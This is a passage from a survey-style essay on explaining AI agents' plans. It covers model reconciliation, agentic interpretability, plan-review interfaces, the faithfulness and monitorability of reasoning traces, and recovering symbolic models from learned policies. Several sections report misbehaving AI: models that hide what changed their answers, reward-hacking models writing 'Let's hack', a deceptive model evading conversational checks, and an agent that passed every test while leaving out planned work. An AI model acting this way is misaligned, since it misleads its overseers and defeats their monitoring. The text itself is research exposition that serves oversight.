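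This method would also handle the two switches. The correction depends on the next state, s′, so it can reward the robot for reaching the safe state whichever switch leads there. The supervisor only needs to see where the robot ended up, not understand the switches. But the robot may have to press the wrong switch during training before the supervisor can object. With expectation alignment, it would press the right one the first time, provided it knew what the supervisor believed.

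## Language models that explain themselves by modelling the user

Expectation alignment needs an explicit model of the user's beliefs, which developers of learned agents rarely have. A language model can infer some of these beliefs from conversation, without anyone writing them down. If a user says they know nothing about gravitational waves, for example, it can adjust its later answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposed using this ability to help people understand the language model itself.

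Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind call much of this work "inspective" because researchers open up the network and examine its parts. They propose an alternative, agentic interpretability, in which a method "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process" by building a mental model of the user, which helps the user build a better mental model of the language model. The language model should therefore volunteer clarifications instead of only answering questions.

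The language model's picture of the user can be implicit, consisting only of the conversation so far, or explicit, such as a graph of what the user understands and finds confusing. The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program works out which ideas a player has almost grasped and sets puzzles that lead the player towards a strategy no human has used. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project points out patterns its developers have overlooked.

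### Testing what the user has learned

Nobody can measure a mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest two indirect tests. Both use a function f(x, y) that describes some property of an input x and the language model's output y, such as whether it refused to answer.

In "case learn", the user wants to learn a property of the model. After the conversation, the user predicts that property for new inputs, and researchers compare each prediction ĉ with the true value c = f(x, y).

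In "case improve", the user wants the model to do better by some human standard. The model might tell a developer that it understands a code base poorly and needs the documentation in its instructions. If the developer adds the documentation, the new version M′ should score higher on average than the old version M:

E[f(x, M′(x))] > E[f(x, M(x))].

The second test gives weaker evidence of understanding, because a developer can follow good advice without knowing why it works. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the test may only measure how much the model has improved.

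The first test can catch a mistake that model reconciliation would miss. In the earlier example, the trained robot avoids dark corridors, but the commander has heard only about debris. A test with a clear but dark corridor would show that the explanation left out darkness.

### A conversation compared with a set of corrections

| | Model reconciliation | Agentic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What the explainer represents | The person's beliefs about the agent's actions, goal and starting state | What the user knows and finds confusing, perhaps only as the text of the conversation |
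| Where explanations come from | Differences between M^R and M^R_h | Whatever the language model writes |
| What counts as success | No plan looks better than the agent's in the corrected model | The user can predict the language model's behaviour or improve it |
| Who checks the truth | A program, which allows only corrections that hold in M^R | The user, by testing predictions where the right answer is available |

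The last row shows the biggest difference, which is that a language model has nothing like M^R to check its explanations against. Kim and colleagues write that models "do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who talk fluently but cannot state the rules of their grammar. They suggest that the user and the model could work out the reasons together, with the user proposing hypothetical cases and the model responding. This would leave much of the checking to the user, even though they need the explanation because they don't understand the model.

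The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the procedure, so two people with the same question may have quite different conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, but still want the final tests to involve people.

They also accept that a conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully. For safety-critical work, such as looking for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may work better. They suggest one way to combine the two, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers would question the model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see.

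Kim and colleagues cite none of the model reconciliation papers, the first of which had appeared eight years before theirs. They trace the idea of mutual mental models to cognitive science, teaching and research on human teams. They do cite Sado and colleagues' 2023 review of explainable goal-driven agents and robots, as well as two papers on human-AI collaboration co-written by Daniel Weld, who had proposed the safe planner with Etzioni in 1994. They may have known the planning work and chosen not to cite it.

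### Aligning people to AI

They do cite *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 411 papers selected from more than 34,000. It argues that most alignment research treats the problem as a one-way process of fitting AI to people. Bidirectional alignment adds a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems.

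Shen and colleagues use one of its categories, "Updating Human Mental Model of AI", for adjusting people's confidence in a system to match its abilities and track record. Despite the similar name, this differs from correcting M^R_h, because a person's level of confidence doesn't identify which of their beliefs is wrong. The commander with the old map could have the right amount of confidence in the robot and still not know about the debris.

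*Co-Alignment* (2025) presents a method in which the human and the AI both adapt during a task, within limits on how much each may change. It reports a 46 per cent improvement in how well the two worked together. However, programs stood in for the people, and the paper leaves open how much an AI system should be allowed to change the way people think.

### Putting a language model in front of a planner

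Planning researchers already have a formal model, and they use language models to make it easier to query. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* explains why a planner cannot achieve all of a user's goals at once. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest achievable. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user could give up to make all the others achievable, with none given up unnecessarily.

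Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match both have to happen in the evening. The minimal conflict is {cook, match}, and giving up either one resolves it. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into a formal query. The explanation program returns {match}, and a second language model turns this into a reply saying the parent would have to cancel the match.

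In the user study, 131 people recruited online worked on a harder version with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. They had 15 minutes to find the combination of goals worth the most points. Neither the planner nor the language models had access to the point values. About half the participants could chat with the system, while the others chose questions from a menu and received answers built from templates.

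| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants with the highest possible score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. Chat users asked half as many questions, but a single question like "Can I add any other goals?" could trigger many formal queries, and each person's questions triggered about 42 on average. Chat users also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Those who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this could be because more motivated participants both asked more and scored higher. The study shows that people preferred the chat, but not that it helped them make better plans.

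Translation can introduce errors both in the user's question and in the final answer. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. The chat shows users how it interpreted their question, so they can notice a mistake. The study did not measure whether the final answers matched the explanation program's output.

Such a check would at least be possible. If the program returns {match} and the language model tells the parent to skip the shopping, another program can compare the two and flag the error. It can also list any conflicts that a summary leaves out. When a language model explains its own behaviour, there is no formal answer like {match} to compare with the text. The explanation may be correct, but this kind of check can't establish whether it is accurate or complete.

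Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, adapt the style of an explanation to the user. Their system, COMPASS, explains plans for teams of robots and human workers. It treats the user's attention and understanding as hidden variables in a POMDP, and chooses how detailed and formal the explanation should be and whether to use a paragraph, a list or bullet points. The utility of each choice is

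5 + 15κ · r^0.88,

where r is the estimated share of similar users who accept explanations of this kind. The factor κ is 1 if the choice suits the user's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it does not. In a demonstration, AI experts had at first accepted 29 explanations written as a paragraph and rejected 8. After many more rejections, the totals were 34 and 57. This lowered r from 0.77 to 0.38 and the utility of a well-matched paragraph from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list.

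In a study of 32 people, each participant rated the detail, tone and format of one explanation, and then of a second one adapted to their preferences. For a plan to construct an office building, their ratings changed as follows:

| Group | People | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Non-experts | 13 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Finance and management experts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

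The last group had only four people, too few to tell us much, and all of them had given the first explanation the highest rating for tone, so that rating could not rise. A bigger problem is that participants chose the style of the second explanation themselves. The ratings therefore measure whether people liked what they had asked for, not whether COMPASS can judge someone's attention and adapt to it.

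COMPASS also has no equivalent of M^R_h. Suppose two site managers are equally attentive, but one wrongly believes that the robots can install wiring. COMPASS would choose the same style for both, and nothing would lead it to correct the mistaken one. Its reward depends on whether users accept an explanation, so a convincing but false explanation receives as much reward as a true one.

### Reviewing an agent's plan before it runs

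Many language-model agents now show users a plan and wait for approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which the user can edit the plan or ask for changes before pressing "Accept Plan". According to the paper, this should clear up ambiguous requests, draw on what the user knows and let the user watch the agent less closely afterwards. *Plover* (2026) describes a similar interface for agents that click and type on a computer, with a summary of what the agent has inferred about the user's goals. In the notation of human-aware planning, the summary shows the user part of M^H_r, the agent's estimate of the user's own goals, so that the user can correct it.

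Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. The study drew on LLM-Modulo, an idea from Kambhampati's laboratory in which a language model suggests plans and a reliable planner corrects them, but had people correct the plans instead.

The participants handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and the agent's initial plans for three of them were flawed. Editing improved one of the flawed plans, but average plan quality fell from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7, largely because people made perfect plans worse. Among participants who could not edit, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit did not make people better at judging which plans to trust. A newer model would write better plans, but people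 might still trust the bad ones if they looked plausible.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, studied software developers who use much newer agents. Five of the ten they interviewed said they had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another recalled a plan that could not work because of a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki.

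The tool Waypoint has a coding agent list the assumptions behind its plan. The agent labels each assumption as supported by a file in the code, taken from an outside source, to be tested later, or unsupported. Developers can reject an assumption, comment on a particular passage or add a test. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the plan mode in Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

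| | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |

The agents followed the Waypoint plans more closely, but better review may not be the reason. Waypoint also told them to work through a list of checks while writing the code, and the two sets of requests differed. In one run with the built-in mode, the agent passed every test of the feature but left out all the planned web and mobile changes. The test results would have misled a user who approved that plan and then stopped watching.

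Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did not score significantly higher on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that developers need to understand the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence more than they need to understand the whole code base. Waypoint's labels help because a developer can open the file cited for an assumption. But the agent writes the list, and it can leave out an assumption it has not identified.

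A symbolic planner could also have missed the constraint in the wiki if nobody had added it to the planner's model. But that model would have listed every precondition the planner used for the action, so someone who knew about the constraint could have seen that it was missing.

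## Whether a reasoning trace explains an answer

Most current language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it often reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. Planning researchers and alignment researchers have both studied these traces closely since 2025, and they seem to disagree. Planning researchers warn against treating traces as explanations, while alignment researchers want developers to keep them readable.

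Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a trace is faithful, meaning that the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. Others ask whether a reader can learn anything useful from the trace about what the model is doing. An unfaithful trace can still be useful in this way. If a student copies an answer and then invents the working, the explanation is unfaithful, but a teacher who finds a neighbour's mistake in it can tell that the student probably copied.

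### Can language models plan?

The planning researchers became interested in traces through their tests of whether language models can plan. Many earlier claims that they can plan relied on common-sense tasks, where a model could have retrieved the answer from its training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam 2022) therefore used problems from planning competitions, and found that the best models of the time performed poorly on them.

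The best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the names, so that taking block d off block c becomes "feast d from c". The new names don't affect a symbolic planner, but a language model can no longer rely on familiar words.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, solved 587 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, according to *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026). *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Mystery Blocksworld of 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash but 33 per cent for GPT-5.4.

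PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 much harder tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They also tested versions in which random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
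| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best symbolic planner tested | 234 | 234 |

These tasks accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is harder, and symbolic planners still have a clear advantage there. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested whether models could find the shortest solution without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the puzzle in all 960 trials, but found a shortest solution in only 27, 24 and 10 per cent of them. Spatial problems are also still difficult. On one part of *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, the best model completed 60 per cent of the planning tasks, while people completed almost all.

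### Traces that a program can check

A program can easily check a plan by running it, but the reasoning trace that precedes the plan is much harder to check. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open model, typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) when it solves a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle. There is no agreed test of whether informal prose of that length is sound reasoning.

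Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models on traces with an exact meaning. The work comes from Kambhampati's laboratory. Each model had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and its training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next from the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

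where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of steps from n to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm writes a "create" line when it discovers a cell and a "close" line when it explores from one. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal.

A checking program replays the trace line by line. It rejects the trace if, for example, a line refers to a wall, closes a cell that no earlier line created, or leads to a different path from the one in the final plan.

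The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and correct path. One network learned from mazes without loops and another from grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each found a correct path, and how many of those correct paths came after an invalid trace.

| Test mazes | Loop-free training: correct | Of these, invalid trace | Random-wall training: correct | Of these, invalid trace |
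|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, as in training | 79.9% | 2.3% | 40.8% | 11.0% |
| Loop-free, with long corridors | 54.0% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| Caves | 0% | – | 62.1% | 14.8% |
| Random walls | 0% | – | 56.2% | 18.9% |

A model trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes wrote invalid traces for 12 per cent of its correct answers at familiar levels of difficulty. It solved only 16 per cent of the hardest mazes, and 48 per cent of those correct answers had invalid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct plan.

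This is a strict test, since one bad line among hundreds makes a trace invalid. The paper's error counts suggest that the traces were quite informative about whether the plan was correct. Over all the test mazes, when a trace was invalid, the plan was correct only about 3 per cent of the time for the model trained on loop-free mazes and about 10 per cent for the other model. When the trace was valid, the plan was almost always correct. Some of this link follows from the checker's rules, which reject a trace that does not match the plan, and some comes from mazes on which the model failed completely. Still, someone with the checker could have used a trace to predict whether the plan was right, although in a maze it is easier to check the plan itself.

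### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the training traces, so that each maze came with the correct path but a trace from some other maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | With correct traces | With swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.1% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
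| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces, but they usually did as well as the others or better. Accuracy was lowest when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that consistency in the traces mattered more than correctness.

After further training that rewarded only correct paths, the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls solved 89 per cent of such mazes, up from 56 per cent. But the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In the model trained on loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 97 or 98 per cent.

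The swapped models show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Without any trace, the loop-free model solved a tenth of its mazes, so the extra text clearly helped, but a person who read it would have learned about the wrong maze. However, these models had no meaningful traces in their training data to learn from, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what they mean.

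### The argument against "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling the text of a trace reasoning or thinking. They say any readable meaning in a trace may be a coincidence, because models learn from human writing and imitate its style, so users cannot rely on that meaning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pointed to the word "aha" in a trace from its R1 model as a sign of sudden insight. In their best-known example, Kambhampati and colleagues reply that when a person says "aha", something has changed in their mind, but the only change in the model's next step is that its input contains one more token.

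The same group also objects to treating long traces as evidence of hard thinking. Its paper *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found only a loose correlation between a trace's length and how much work A* needed. On 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, a model trained on mazes solved five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

Making traces look human can also have drawbacks. R1's predecessor mixed English and Chinese in its traces. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, retraining it to write readable English made its answers less accurate, and nobody showed that its reasoning had become more valid. They also cite their own study, in which seeing a trace or a summary of one made people who could not check a model's answer more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

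As an alternative, they suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, an addition PA is useful if

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

This formula does not require PA to make sense to a person. The argument covers only the raw trace, not the commands an agent sends to other programs, which have to make sense outside the model.

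*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that traces help produce the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps towards it, but denies that they faithfully explain the computation.

### How often traces mention what changed the answer

Alignment researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

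In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 per cent for a newer DeepSeek model. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 36 per cent of the time, and hints about the user's opinion 54 per cent of the time.

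The exact rates depend on the method used to judge the traces. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points.

Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on ordinary benchmarks without them. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it sometimes.

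These tests are relevant to both questions. A trace that leaves out the hint misrepresents how the model got its answer and omits something a reader would want to know. But a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else, so a high score does not show that the trace is accurate.

Young's results also show that an incomplete trace can be worth reading, because it can reveal what the final answer omits. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers.

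### What a reader can use

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations jointly proposed that a second program, called a monitor, should read the trace and flag signs of misbehaviour (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They included Anca Dragan, who wrote the formula for legible motion, and Victoria Krakovna and David Lindner, whose work on side effects was described earlier.

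One reason traces might reveal misbehaviour is that a model may tend to write down what it is doing. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces.

The other reason is that for hard tasks a model may have to use the trace. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. The only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write a token and read it in again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues expect that people can usually understand the trace, because models learn from so much human language, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

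Some researchers concede that reasoning traces are incomplete but argue that a trace can be useful without being fully faithful. They also warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, since the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures usefulness directly. It scores traces on legibility and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models it tested scored high on both. But an explanation that a model invented after settling on its answer could also score high on coverage, so this tests only the second question. The swapped maze traces would score badly, because nobody could find the path using a trace from a different maze.

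Corrêa and colleagues used traces in a similar way. When they replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original domain in its traces for four of the eight domains, and never for the other four. They suspected that recognising a domain might help the model, but it solved seven fewer tasks in each group than it had with the original names. The traces showed which domains the model recognised, which the plans alone did not, but recognition apparently made little difference to the scores.

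A more direct test compares a monitor that reads the trace with one that sees only the model's actions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, but that their tasks and measures differ too much to compare the companies.

Davies and Bearman also report signs that traces are becoming less useful. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any trace. That ability weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require the model to write down its reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's traces harder to monitor than before but still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about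 its strongest models.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make traces more useful to monitors, even in models whose traces have become less useful. The paper distinguishes three ways reading a trace can fail: the trace may omit the information, it may express the information in a way nobody can follow, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear trace. Missing information is the most serious failure, according to the paper, because a better reader cannot make up for it. It is not yet clear how well the gains last through further training.

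### From small maze models to large language models

Unlike large language models, the maze models had never seen human language. This difference matters because Korbak and colleagues base their hope for readable traces on a model's exposure to human language.

Valmeekam and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on A* traces written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but their figures show a different pattern.

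| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free, with short dead ends | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Loop-free, with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Training on correct traces gave the best result on four of the five kinds of maze. Training on swapped traces beat training on paths alone only on the random-wall mazes, by half a percentage point. With correct traces, every correct answer on the loop-free mazes also had a valid trace, but only a third of correct answers on the cave mazes did. The meaning of the traces seems to have mattered more for this model than for the small ones, at least on mazes like those it had trained on.

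Kambhampati and colleagues, however, report that existing Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after fine-tuning on incorrect traces than on correct ones. So the finding that traces can help without being true is not limited to mazes. We still do not know how often the traces of a model like GPT-6 Astra are true, because nobody has a checker for them. One way to find out more is to compare the traces with what happens inside the network, which the next section covers.

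In reply to the alignment researchers, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that no theory links the meaning of a trace to the answer, and add that even supporters of monitoring call the link fragile. For safety-critical work, they recommend that an independent program or person verify the solution, instead of relying on the trace.

That is good advice when someone can say exactly what a correct solution is, as in a maze. But a verifier checks whether a plan reaches the stated goal, and a plan that does can still cause damage. The softbot told to free disk space would pass such a check after deleting the user's only copy of a paper. If the lack of a backup appeared in its trace, a monitor could stop the softbot before it deleted the file, even if the rest of the trace was unfaithful.

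## Finding a symbolic model in a learned policy

A reasoning trace may leave out whatever determined the answer, so researchers have also looked for other evidence of what a trained network has learned. Human-aware planning would benefit most from a substitute for M^R, the agent's own model, that lists what each action requires and changes in words the user shares. Model reconciliation and the 1994 safety test could then work with learned policies too.

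The list would have to be true of the network as well as the world. The explanation about debris does not meet this requirement for a robot that had actually learned to avoid dark corridors.

### Learning preconditions from a simulator

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts with concepts that the user lists, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". A program trains a classifier for each concept on examples of states where the concept does and does not hold. The classifiers then turn the agent's own state, which may be an image or the contents of a game console's memory, into a set of fluents.

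The user then proposes an alternative plan and asks why the agent did not follow it. In the running example, from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key, and the user asks why it did not just walk left. The program simulates the user's plan and finds that the move fails. To find out why, it does the following:

1. List every concept that is false in the state where the action failed.
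2. Collect other states by taking random walks from states in the two plans.
3. Whenever the same action works in one of these states, cross off every concept that is false there, since the action evidently does not need it.
4. Return one of the remaining concepts. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is too small.

Here the answer is that moving left requires that no skull be on the left. The warning in step 4 is valuable because a symbolic planner with no fluent for a vase gives no sign that the fluent is missing.

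If the user's plan works but costs more, the program has to explain the cost. It estimates

C_abs({c_1, …, c_k}, a),

the lowest cost of action a in any state where the concepts c_1 to c_k all hold. It then looks for small sets of concepts whose minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. If that plan costs 20 and attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, the program only needs to mention the attack.

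A concept can also survive step 3 by luck. If it holds in a fraction p of all states, each success in a state where it holds multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/p. For a concept that holds in a tenth of states, one success raises the odds tenfold. For "not on a rope", which holds in almost every state, a success barely changes the odds.

This affected the results. The program found the right precondition for all four alternative plans in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for three of them. It did better on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and its confidence in its cost explanations there was above 0.99. In these variants, a push cost 10 instead of 1 if a switch was off or if the player stood on certain squares. Thirteen students played the games and suggested the concepts.

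Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the explanations on students. Nineteen out of 20 preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations of costs, the main text reports that 16 out of 20 preferred the version with concepts, but an appendix gives the number as 14, which would not be a statistically significant majority.

In another study, 48 students played a version of Sokoban in which they could push boxes only when a switch was on. Those who read the missing precondition after a failed push finished in 44 seconds on average. Those who saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas a trained agent relies on, took 134 seconds. The comparison was rather one-sided because the text stated the solution, while the map highlighted the switch without showing what to do with it.

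None of these experiments explained a trained network's decisions. Sreedharan and colleagues produced the plans by playing the games and took their samples from the game simulators. The preconditions are therefore facts about the games, and would also be the agent's reasons if it chose its plan by reasoning correctly with the same model. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that otherwise the explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than they should. For example, this method would cite the debris as the reason the robot avoids dark corridors.

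### Asking an agent what it can do

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, also use concepts supplied by the user, but they describe the agent instead of the game. In their example game, a hero, Link, has to defeat a monster, Ganon, and escape with a key. Link's actions are keystrokes, and a list of those would tell a user very little, so their program describes Link's capabilities in a STRIPS-like notation. For example, if Link is next to a living Ganon, Link can reach a state in which Ganon is dead.

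The program gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into the user's concepts. Each change in the translated record becomes a candidate capability. The program then works out each capability's preconditions and effects. A concept might have to be true, have to be false or not matter, so the program picks two of these hypotheses and constructs a test whose expected result differs between them. To find out whether Ganon has to be alive, it places Link beside a living Ganon and gives the agent the goal of reaching a state without Ganon. If the agent succeeds, the program discards the hypothesis that Ganon has to be dead already.

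Verma and colleagues prove that the resulting descriptions fit all the observed behaviour, and that the agent has every capability described. With unlimited observations, the program would eventually find every capability that the user's concepts can express. The proofs assume a deterministic, fully visible world and a vocabulary rich enough to describe the capabilities exactly.

They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other state that looks the same in the user's vocabulary. This assumption fails for some of the side effects discussed earlier. If the user has no word for the vase, a room with a broken vase looks the same as one with an intact vase, but the agent cannot get from the first to the second. The guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible damage that the user has no word for.

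Verma and colleagues tested the method on four grid games. Half of the agents used A* search and the other half followed hand-written policies, not learned ones. The policy agents usually needed more queries because they often failed to reach the specified states. A search agent looks for a way to reach any state it is given, whereas a policy may never lead to a state that the agent's actions could reach. In a user study, people who read the capability descriptions predicted the agent's behaviour faster and more accurately than people who had only the list of keystrokes.

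A user could learn from such a description that an agent is able to delete a file with no backup, but not whether the agent is likely to do so.

### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an algorithm can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), with a known limit on its error. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term for everything from learned simulators to video generators.

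Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and always responds in the same way. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach s at some point, then be in s′ on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal ψ up to depth n,

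P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest achievable probability of ψ).

The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes its first action. Take the robot with slipping wheels, whose move action works nine times in ten, and suppose that it can drive back to A after each success. Its goal is either to tuck its arm first and then succeed in at most k of its next 20 attempts to move, or to crouch first and then succeed in more than k. If k is 17, the robot crouches, because it is more likely to succeed more than 17 times (68 per cent). If k is 18, it tucks its arm, because it is more likely to succeed at most 18 times (61 per cent). From this switch at k = 18, the algorithm estimates the move's probability of success as (18 − ½)/20, or 0.875.

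In general, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The robot's goal has a depth of 41, because each of the 20 attempts involves two subgoals and the first action adds one more. With no failures, the error is at most 0.067. An agent that does only half as well as possible could have an error of up to 0.095, but longer goals would lower that limit. An agent that handles long goals even moderately well must therefore know a lot about its environment.

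The bound is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, even a perfect agent tested on goals of depth 401 could be wrong by 0.0022, more than twice the true probability, so it might treat the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents that optimize only for the next step need not learn anything about the probabilities.

The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17 for the least trained agents on goals of depth 10 to 0.03 for the most trained agents on goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, each agent learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, unlike a model-free network. The algorithm recovered that model without access to the agent's internals.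 This shows that the algorithm works, but it does not test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent trained without a model must have one anyway.

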